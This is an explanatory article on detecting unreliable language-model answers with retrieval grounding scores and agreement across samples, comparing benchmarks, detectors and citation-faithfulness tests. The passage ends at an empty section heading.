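# Grounding checks and agreement across samples as signs that a language model's answer is unreliable

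## What do the two signals measure, and why are they only proxies?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers to factual questions are usually fluent, and wrong answers are about as fluent as right ones. Researchers call wrong or unsupported answers hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers.

Two widely used checks can flag doubtful answers with little compute. One compares the answer with documents found by a search step and produces a grounding score. The other puts the same question to the model several times and produces an agreement score, which measures how closely the answers match in meaning. Both scores are proxies because they measure something that tends to go along with truth, rather than truth itself.

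People use proxies because the correct answer is usually unavailable when they need to judge a reply. A researcher testing a model on trivia questions can mark every reply against an answer key, but someone who types a question into a chatbot has no key. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted a method that works even on new questions to which humans may not know the answer. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, point out that many commercial models return only text, so outsiders cannot inspect the probabilities behind it, and that a fact-checking database only covers the facts it contains. Asking the model the same question again and comparing its answers requires neither the probabilities nor a database.

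### Answers from the weights, answers from retrieved text

In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights (billions of numbers) until the model predicts the next token well in an enormous body of text. The weights tend to store facts more strongly when the text repeats them. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, Lionel Messi probably appeared many times in the training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are likely to be spread evenly over many professions, so the word the model produces may well be false. Both continuations are answers from pre-training, meaning that the model produces them from what its weights store, without relying on any document.

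In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool finds passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model continues from the passages and question together. For example, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave their models three Wikipedia passages for each question that called for a long answer. Retrieval changes the text on which each next-token prediction depends. Unlike further training, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) notes. The answer can therefore come from the passages, from pre-training or from a mixture of the two, and these cases look alike to a reader.

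### Why one question can get several answers

At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities from which the next token is drawn. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. At 0.5 these become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100 per cent, which amounts to greedy decoding. Above zero, one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer, because every later prediction depends on the words already written.

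At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time, so perfect agreement among its samples would not be evidence that the answer is reliable. The experiments therefore draw the samples at a higher temperature than the answer being tested. Manakul and colleagues produced the answer at temperature 0 and compared it with twenty samples drawn at temperature 1. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also compares a deterministic answer with samples drawn at high temperature. Farquhar and colleagues measured disagreement over ten samples at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer drawn at 0.1, which they took as the model's best attempt.

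### Both checks on one question

For example, a model might be asked "How long does a hard-boiled egg keep in the fridge?" and reply "one week", which is also the trusted answer.

The grounding check tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, meaning that the text states the answer or that the answer follows from it. If a food-safety page in the prompt gives a week as the limit, an answer of a week is supported. Methods range from counting shared words to testing for entailment, which holds when the truth of one text makes another true. The agreement check doesn't use the retrieved text. Instead, the model is asked the same question several times, and the check measures how well the replies agree. If nine of ten replies amount to a week ("seven days", "about a week") and one gives five days, agreement is high, provided the check compares meanings rather than wordings, as measures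 such as semantic entropy are designed to do.

Grounding checks assume that unsupported claims are false more often than supported ones. Agreement checks assume that a model will repeat an answer across samples if its weights make the right answer likely, and will give different answers otherwise. Both assumptions describe tendencies, so either can fail on a given answer.

### Supported is one thing, correct is another

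An answer is correct if it is true of the world or, in an experiment, if it matches a trusted reference answer. Many papers call supported answers "faithful" and correct answers "factual". An answer can have either property without the other, as in the egg question.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The retrieved page says one week. The model answers "one week". | The retrieved page is a careless blog that says three weeks. The model answers "three weeks". |
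| **Unsupported** | The retrieved page explains how to peel eggs and gives no storage time. The model answers "one week" from pre-training. | The retrieved page is the one about peeling. The model answers "three weeks". |

A grounding score measures whether an answer is supported by the retrieved passages (the rows of this table), but the user wants to know whether it is correct (the columns). Designers of such scores often state this limit explicitly. The scoring prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering on company documents, defines faithfulness as grounding in the retrieved evidence, "not factual correctness against the reference". The same prompt instructs the grader to count common knowledge as supported even when no passage states it, so the score does not separate the rows exactly. The procedures for measuring faithfulness and factuality can also be very similar.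 *Listen to the Context* (2025), which deals with questions about climate, checks claims for both in nearly the same way and changes only the evidence. It uses the passages the model was given to check faithfulness, and passages fetched separately for each claim from a knowledge base to check factuality. A claim that passes this factuality check is therefore still only supported by a source, though a larger one that someone has decided to trust.

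Published figures for how often unsupported claims turn out to be false vary widely. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of news articles and found that over 90% of the material added from outside the article was erroneous, which made lack of support a strong sign of error in those summaries.

Fadeeva and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they split long answers into single claims and labelled each one for both support and truth. With Llama 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 62.6% of the claims were unsupported, but 91.0% of all claims were true. Even if the remaining 9% were all unsupported, about 86% of the unsupported claims would still be true. However, the prompt asked the model to draw half its claims from its own knowledge, which raises the unsupported share. Also, human checkers reviewed only the claims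 that an automatic labeller had marked false or unverifiable. The labeller's "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, so some claims counted as true are probably false, but not enough to close the gap with the 2020 figure. The newer models were answering mostly explanatory questions on well-documented subjects, where a claim added from pre-training has a good chance of being right.

How far the grounding assumption holds depends on the model and the task, so anyone using the score has to find out how far it holds for theirs. An unsupported claim can be harmless. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The source text does not mention the date, but it may be accurate.

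### Errors that move and errors that stay put

Good examples support the agreement assumption. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. There were hundreds of possible wrong dates and the model had not learned the right one well, so its answers varied. A user who had asked three times would have had reason to doubt the answers.

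Farquhar and colleagues call such errors arbitrary because the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the outcome of the draws. In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. They distinguish these errors from systematic ones, where the model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception or its reasoning fails the same way each time. They do not guarantee that their method catches systematic errors. If a model answers "three weeks" to the egg question ten times out of ten, the agreement is perfect and the check does not detect the error.

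A systematic error may not mean that the fact is absent from the model's weights. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that many errors persisted even though the model answered questions about the relevant facts correctly when asked one at a time, so the model had the facts but combined them wrongly.

Some cases fall between the two kinds. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but over ten trials the model's answers varied between 2 and 3. If nine of the ten had been "2", a high agreement score would have made the wrong answer look reliable.

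The papers define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, where the answers vary from sample to sample, and later work such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps that sense. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for a confident error that no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings ever corrects. If some such change does correct the error, they call it a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion by their test, since the right answer sometimes appears. The birthday answer would count as a confabulation under both definitions if no rewording ever produced the true date.

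Kim and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often a model that answers a question wrongly can also answer it correctly. They tested two mid-sized open models on trivia and other short factual questions without supplying any documents, so the models had only their weights to draw on. When the researchers tried about ten rewordings of each question, 62% of the wrong answers were corrected under at least one rewording and 36% never were. In the remaining cases, the model at some point said it was unsure. Resampling one fixed question is a weaker probe than trying all those rewordings, so it would presumably produce the right answer less often.

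### From a score to a flag

Both checks produce a number. To turn it into a decision, the user needs a threshold, a chosen value beyond which the system flags the answer as doubtful. The choice of threshold affects which answers are flagged. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model claims that the best time to harvest chestnuts is the 10–30 day ripening window. The retrieved passage mentions the window but never calls it the best time, and the grounding tool AlignScore gives the claim 0.61 out of 1. A system that flags scores under 0.7 would flag this claim, but it would pass if the threshold were 0.5. Intermediate scores are common, with more than 40% of the claims in their long answers scoring between 0.1 and 0.9.

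A threshold can miss bad answers or flag good ones. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that the detector flags. Here are five answers with invented doubt scores, where higher means more doubtful.

| Answer | Doubt score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.5 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Flagging every answer that scores above 0.7 catches one wrong answer, A, but misses the other, C. It flags no right answers, so the false positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches both wrong answers but also flags B, one of the three right answers, so the false positive rate rises to 0.33.

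Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold first. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Wrong answer A scores above all three right answers, B, D and E, while wrong answer C scores above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

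Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its AUROC is good, because AUROC does not account for how rare errors are. About 6% of the claims in the Llama answers were false. In 1,000 claims with that error rate, a detector that catches 80% of false claims at a false positive rate of 10% would flag 48 of the 60 false claims and 94 of the 940 true ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

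AUROC also shows how much worse a proxy is at detecting what the user cares about than at detecting what it is meant to measure. On Fadeeva and colleagues' long answers from Llama 3B Instruct, AlignScore reached 0.86 at detecting unsupported claims, which is what it is meant to do. At detecting wrong answers, on four sets of short factual questions put to the same model, it scored between 0.57 and 0.68. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.86 on the same four sets. The two AlignScore results are not strictly comparable, because one comes from long answers and the other from short ones, but a drop of that size is hard to explain by length alone.

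## How is an answer scored against retrieved text?

A grounding score can be a count of shared words, or it can be a second language model's verdict on every claim in the answer. Several methods fall between these two, using progressively more of the text's meaning and mostly requiring more computation. An invented example shows the differences. The retrieved text contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", and the model answers "The bridge opened in 1923 after eight years of work". The answer swaps the last two digits of the year, so the source contradicts it.

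### Counting shared words

The cheapest grounding score is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the retrieved text:

score = answer words found in the retrieved text ÷ all answer words

The false answer about the bridge scores 0.9 because nine of its ten words match. A faithful paraphrase, "Construction lasted eight years and finished with a 1932 opening", scores only 0.3 because just three of its ten words match: "eight", "years" and "1932". Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 would therefore accept the false answer and flag the true one. Counting pairs of neighbouring words, as some versions of the standard measure ROUGE do, doesn't help, because seven of nine pairs match in the false answer and only one of nine in the paraphrase.

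Word counting needs no model and almost no computation. It can detect an answer unrelated to the passage, but it gives every word equal weight, and whether the claim in the bridge answer is true depends on a single word.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers (3,072 of them in one of OpenAI's models). Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

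cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, turns this into a doubt score by comparing the answer with each retrieved passage and keeping the best match:

doubt = 1 − the highest cos(answer, passage)

The paraphrase does much better here, because "construction" and "work" have similar embeddings. But the false answer also does well, because it concerns the same bridge, the same event and the same length of time, and the wrong year is a small part of what its embedding represents. Both answers would get low doubt scores, and the false one might not get the higher score.

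Embeddings can also compare single words. Sinha calculates the share of content words in the answer that don't reach a similarity of 0.3 with any word in the source. "1923" would almost certainly reach that threshold, since the source contains another year from the same period.

Embeddings are cheap. Sinha ran all the embedding experiments described below on one rented graphics card for less than a dollar.

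### Testing for entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. An embedding model compresses each text separately before anyone compares them, whereas an entailment model processes both together, so it can set "1923" directly against "1932". Sinha's version works sentence by sentence:

doubt = 1 − the lowest, over the answer's sentences, of the highest P(passage entails sentence)

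The method finds the passage that best supports each sentence of the answer, then scores the whole answer by its least supported sentence. A good entailment model might give the false bridge answer a probability of 0.02 and the paraphrase 0.95 (again invented numbers), for doubt scores of 0.98 and 0.05. This is the first method to rank the false answer as more doubtful for the right reason, which is that the retrieved text doesn't support it.

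However, the formula tests each passage separately, so a sentence can fail when two passages support it together but neither does alone.

Entailment models are usually small encoders, which classify text rather than write it, and they run once for every pair of sentence and passage. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called RoBERTa-large on a standard reading test, and it reached 90.2% accuracy. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model with the same training reached 91.1% but needed about fifteen times as much computation per query. GPT-4o reached 95.5% without special training. However, the task was to decide whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. That is easier than checking an existing answer, because the checker doesn't have to detect errors in the answer, such as a wrong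 digit.

### Splitting the answer into claims

The bridge sentence makes two claims, that the bridge opened in 1923 and that the work took eight years. The source contradicts the first and supports the second, but an entailment score for the whole sentence doesn't show which is which. FActScore, a method from 2023, established the practice of splitting a text into single claims and checking each one. Its score is the share of claims that a trusted source supports:

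score = supported claims ÷ all claims

The bridge answer gets 1/2. MiniCheck followed in 2024 with a trained classifier that uses little compute to do the checking step against a given document. FActScore and most of its successors looked for evidence in outside sources, whereas a grounding check has to use the retrieved text.

A recent tool shows how the whole procedure works for retrieved text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, use a language model, GPT-4o mini by default, at each step:

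1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own, keeping negations, quantities and dates. It doesn't see the retrieved text at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.
2. The tool divides the retrieved text into overlapping blocks of 25 sentences. The model labels each claim against each block as entailed, contradicted or absent. One contradiction outweighs any support, and otherwise one supporting block is enough.
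3. The model checks each claim again against the full text. This step can rescue a claim whose evidence lies in separate blocks. In the paper's example, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days, and it takes three separate sentences of the source to confirm this.
4. If any claim is contradicted or absent, the tool flags the whole answer.

Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims can give a very different result from a strict rule that flags any unsupported claim. An answer with nineteen supported claims and one invented claim scores 0.95 under the FActScore formula, but the strict rule flags it.

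Yu and colleagues spent US$0.0104 per answer. Splitting an answer into claims is also difficult when the answer is very short. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) excluded answers of one or two tokens for this reason, and found that RAGAS, a popular claim-splitting tool, sometimes returned no score even for longer answers.

### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also give a language model the source and the answer and ask whether the answer is faithful to the source. Sinha's prompt allows only two replies, "faithful" or "hallucination". With GPT-4o mini, this costs about $0.10 per thousand checks, roughly a hundredth of the price of the claim-by-claim procedure, although part of the difference is probably due to shorter documents.

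*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) turns a judge's verdicts into a score on which a threshold can be set. It asks GPT-3.5 to reason step by step and then judge the answer, usually five times, and takes the share of "yes" votes. If four of five runs object to the year 1923, the doubt score is 0.8. Only the judge is repeated, so the score measures how consistent the judge's verdicts are, not whether the original model would give the same answer again.

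ChainPoll reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on its authors' own four test sets, against 0.67 for the next best published method. Both authors work for Galileo, which sells the method as part of a product. GPT-4 alone labeled two of the four sets, and ChainPoll's GPT-3.5 judge may agree with GPT-4 more readily than it would with people.

### What trained checkers achieve on RAGTruth

Comparing these methods fairly requires answers in which people have already marked the unsupported parts. The usual dataset is RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024). Six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, wrote its answers without being told to make errors. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the test set has 900 answers for each of three tasks: answering questions from web passages, summarising news articles and turning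 structured Yelp data into prose.

Human annotators marked the unsupported words and recorded whether each marked span conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. An answer counts as unsupported if it contains at least one marked span. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of the smallest Llama 2 model's answers were unsupported.

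Most papers on RAGTruth report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported answers that the checker flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. For example, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to flag answers. It flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and 740 of those were labeled unsupported, so its precision was 81%.

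The original human labels miss many errors. When annotators rechecked 408 of the answers for the RAGTruth++ dataset, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled almost the whole test set and found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as error-free. Their figures imply that roughly 40% of the answers marked this way contained something unsupported. In one, the source reports that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Some of the 176 flags counted as wrong in the Llama experiment were therefore probably right. In *TPA* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, matched the human labels on 82% of 450 answers, and it may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with them.

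Some trained checkers mark the unsupported words instead of scoring the whole answer. LettuceDetect (2025), for example, is a small encoder that classifies every token. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) says that RAGTruth's official measure compares the characters a detector marks with those the annotators marked. In the bridge answer, a perfect detector marks only the four characters of "1923". A detector that marks the whole 51-character sentence also catches the error, but its precision is 4/51, or about 8%.

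Yu and colleagues compared LettuceDetect with their claim-by-claim tool and with HHEM, a trained scorer from the company Vectara that gives one consistency score per answer. On the relabelled test set, F1 for whole answers was 0.68 for LettuceDetect, 0.72 for HHEM and 0.85 for the claim-by-claim tool. About 90% of the two trained checkers' flags were correct, but they caught only 55% and 61% of the unsupported answers. The claim-by-claim tool caught 92%, and 78% of its flags were correct.

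These results may favour the new tool somewhat, since its developers also produced the labels, and a language model chose which answers they re-examined. On RAGTruth++, which another group labelled, the tool still led with 0.78, against 0.42 for HHEM and 0.37 for LettuceDetect. But a single prompt to GPT-4o mini, without splitting, scored 0.73, so most of the advantage over the trained checkers seems to come from using a general language model. Splitting helped far more with locating the error, where F1 for the marked characters was 0.40 with the full procedure and 0.08 with the single prompt. Someone who only needs to know whether to distrust an answer may not find the extra processing worthwhile.

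Other trained detectors also use information from inside the model that wrote the answer. *TPA* traces what contributed to each predicted token and reached an F1 of 0.87 on answers from Mistral 7B. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained AlignScore on fragments of the answer together with the text that most influenced them. They report 0.77 and 0.82 on two sets of Llama answers. These scores may not be comparable with the others, because when they vary the threshold, they appear to count correct answers accepted rather than bad answers detected. Both methods need the weights of the model that produced the answer.

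### Sinha's test of similarity scores

A detector can have a high F1 score and still flag many good answers. In a December 2025 preprint, Sinha measured this directly, using a detector that averaged the three scores described earlier (embeddings, entailment and word-by-word similarity) with equal weight. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold so that about 95% of a set of answers known to be unsupported would exceed it, a procedure called conformal calibration. The false positive rate is then the share of good answers flagged when the detector is set to catch nearly all unsupported ones.

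| Dataset | Where the unsupported answers came from | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they don't fit the passage, even when they come from a question on a similar topic. Their average doubt score was 0.49, against 0.11 for the right answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for right ones. Catching 95% of the false answers required a threshold of 0.06, which also flagged every right answer. A threshold that caught 80% of the false answers still flagged 90% of the right ones.

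Sinha then tried to rule out a weak detector as the explanation. Used separately on HaluEval, the embedding and entailment scores each had a false positive rate of 100%, as did a larger embedding model from OpenAI, and the word-by-word score had a rate of 98%. GPT-4o mini as a judge had a rate of 7% (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%), but it caught only 67% of the false answers. If set to catch the same share, the embedding-based detector would still flag about 78% of the correct answers. Sinha concludes that errors by modern models stay so close to the source in meaning that similarity scores cannot detect them, but a model that reasons about the facts can.

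### How well the result holds up

Flagging 100% of the right answers is suspicious because it is worse than guessing. A detector that assigned scores at random and caught 95% of the false answers would flag about 95% of the right ones. The similarity scores were also worse than random at lower catch rates, flagging 90% of the right answers where chance would give 80%, and 78% where it would give 67%. If false answers merely resembled right ones in meaning, the detector should do about as well as chance, so something else about HaluEval must have skewed the scores.

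The likely cause is that its false answers were written deliberately, although Sinha calls them real errors. *HaluEval* (2023) explains that the researchers instructed ChatGPT to write false answers in two ways and then select the more plausible one, such as "U.S. Highway 70" where the truth was U.S. Highway 60. Friel and Sanyal rejected the dataset for this reason. They also noticed that in its question-answering part, the false answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. By their counts, a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the false answers with a false positive rate of 10%, without looking at the source.

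That crude rule beats every similarity method in Sinha's comparison. It also suggests why those methods did poorly. A long false answer can repeat much of the passage and so look well grounded, while a correct answer of two or three words shares little with a whole paragraph. This explanation assumes the preprint used the question-answering part, as its description of false answers paired with correct ones implies.

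Other work confirms that HaluEval is unusual. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model as a detector and got an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions. The same kind of detector got 0.67 when trained and tested on RAGTruth's questions. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of essentially 1 on HaluEval and at most 0.84 on RAGTruth. Detectors that can learn the style of HaluEval's false answers identify them easily, and neither those successes nor the failure of similarity scores is much evidence of how well these methods detect natural errors. The problem may extend beyond this dataset, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often matched more sophisticated detectors.

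The 88% false-alarm rate on RAGTruth is therefore the more important number. It comes from only 65 supported answers, of which the detector flagged 57. If 40% of those 65 contained errors that the original annotators missed, about 26 of the flags could have been justified. Removing all 26 would leave 31 false alarms among 39 good answers, which is still 79%. The detector does seem to fail on natural errors, though the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

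The 50% rate on WikiBio is weak evidence because about 92% of the 238 biographies contained errors, so the rate depends on no more than about 19 clean ones. In the paper's own averages, unsupported answers have the higher doubt score on both datasets, 0.16 against 0.07 on WikiBio and 0.33 against 0.30 on HaluEval. This contradicts Sinha's claim that the scores ran in the opposite direction on WikiBio, which Sinha uses to argue that detection gets harder as models improve. That argument may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

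The preprint is least convincing where it extends its conclusion to entailment models. Sinha built approximations "in the style of" two competing systems instead of running the systems themselves. One approximation, a pair of entailment models with calibrated scores, caught 93% of HaluEval's false answers with a false positive rate of 57%, which is too high for most uses but far better than chance. Other studies' results on RAGTruth allow a comparison of stronger checkers. The false positive rates below, except Sinha's, are estimates from the published precision and recall. For the relabelled answers, the estimates assume that about 60% are unsupported, as the relabelling figures imply.

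| Checker | Tested by | RAGTruth answers used | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three similarity scores | Sinha | Sample from all tasks, original labels | 95% | 88% |
| Claim-by-claim check with GPT-4o mini | Yu and colleagues | All tasks, new labels | 92% | about 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Chen and colleagues | Questions, original labels | 86% | about 20% |
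| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | Chen and colleagues | Questions, original labels | 70% | about 9% |
| HHEM | Yu and colleagues | All tasks, new labels | 61% | about 11% |
| LettuceDetect | Yu and colleagues | All tasks, new labels | 55% | about 8% |

HHEM works much like an entailment model, with the retrieved text as the first text and the answer as the second. It flags about one good answer in nine. Small trained checkers can therefore detect a good share of natural errors without a large model's reasoning. But none of the methods in the table catches nine in ten unsupported answers without also flagging a large share of good ones.

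The judge's rate in Sinha's test was also low partly because that judge rarely flagged answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HaluEval's questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 87% of the false answers and, by the same calculation, flagged about 24% of the right ones.

All of these figures come from fairly short sources. The passages for RAGTruth's questions are typically about 1,200 characters long, whereas a real system may retrieve many pages. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ with sources of up to 94,000 characters, and every detector they compared by length did worse on the long ones. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.73 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000, and the judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. People also find the task hard, and individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training.

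## Can a grounding score show that an answer came from pre-training?

When an answer gets a low grounding score, people often conclude that the model ignored the retrieved text and answered from pre-training. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, drew this conclusion about GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking. For each of 47 scientific questions, the models received the text of ten documents, some of them irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each answer into claims and looked for support in the documents. On average, it found support for about 56% of GPT-5.5's claims and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, compared with 74% for an ordinary RAG system built on Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both good at picking out the relevant documents, so Michaels and Johnson inferred that the two models had written their answers mostly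 from pre-trained knowledge.

The answers may have come from pre-training, but the grounding scores can't show it. A grounding score compares the text of an answer with the text of the documents and doesn't measure how the model produced the answer. The prompts also required the model to synthesize several passages, which tends to produce sentences that no single passage states. Michaels and Johnson checked some answers by hand, but they did not alter or remove documents to see whether the answers changed.

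### How the inference fails in both directions

Suppose again that the retrieved text contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", and that the model answers "Construction began in about 1924". The model may have subtracted eight from 1932, in which case the answer came entirely from the passage. But the two sentences share almost no words, and an entailment model that is poor at arithmetic will give the answer a low score. A check that counts shared words can also give a paraphrase a low score. If a model miscopies 1932 as 1923, the passage doesn't support the answer, even though the answer came from it.

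The opposite failure is harder to notice. If the bridge's opening date appeared many times in the pre-training data, the model might answer "1932" whatever the search step returns. If the retrieved passage also gives 1932, the answer scores high on every method, even though the passage may not have affected it.

Citations make this second failure more serious, because readers take a citation as a statement of where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties that earlier work had often confused. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was among those retrieved and had a causal influence on the statement. (This is a stricter sense of "faithful" than the usual one, which only means supported.)

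Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. If the model used the document, the citation is faithful. If it produced "Berlin" from pre-training and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and they call it post-rationalised. The output is identical in both cases, so comparing the answer with the document can't distinguish them. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife merely because it contains the word "Berlin". That citation is also post-rationalised, but it is incorrect, so an entailment check might catch it.

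*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) provides some evidence about how such citations arise, based on the internals of a model with eight billion parameters. According to a later summary in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), the model uses shallow heuristics to choose the citation in parallel with writing the answer.

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation, and researchers have now tested both. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer, or at least how the model reaches it. Adding irrelevant material should leave the citation unchanged, provided the answer stays the same.

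### Planting the answer's words in another passage

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, along with five passages for each question. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and asked the question again. A phrase of two to four tokens without context doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words.

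The result depended heavily on which document they altered:

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One that the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| One that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

According to the paper's abstract, "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. This figure is the share of altered documents that were cited in the last of three conditions, the one most likely to elicit a citation, counting only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer. It doesn't mean that 57% of Command R+'s ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

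In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer, choosing the four with the most characters, and append them to a passage that the sentence did not cite. In the main version, this is a retrieved passage that the answer did not use. The passage originally cited stays in the prompt.
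3. They ask the question again with the same prompt, find the sentence that best matches the original one, and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

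| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth (questions only) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these differences explains its low rate. A rate measured on one collection of documents shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

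These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, even though the altered passages were of the same kind. Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan scored every claim, including those where the planted words did not reappear. They found that the four words reappear in 60–74% of answers even without planting. But if every moved citation on NQ came from just 60% of the claims, the rate among those claims would be only about 23%, still well below 57%. The citation format probably matters too. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed one citation per sentence, while Command R+ can attach several to one phrase, so an altered document can gain a citation without another document losing one.

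### What the control corrected

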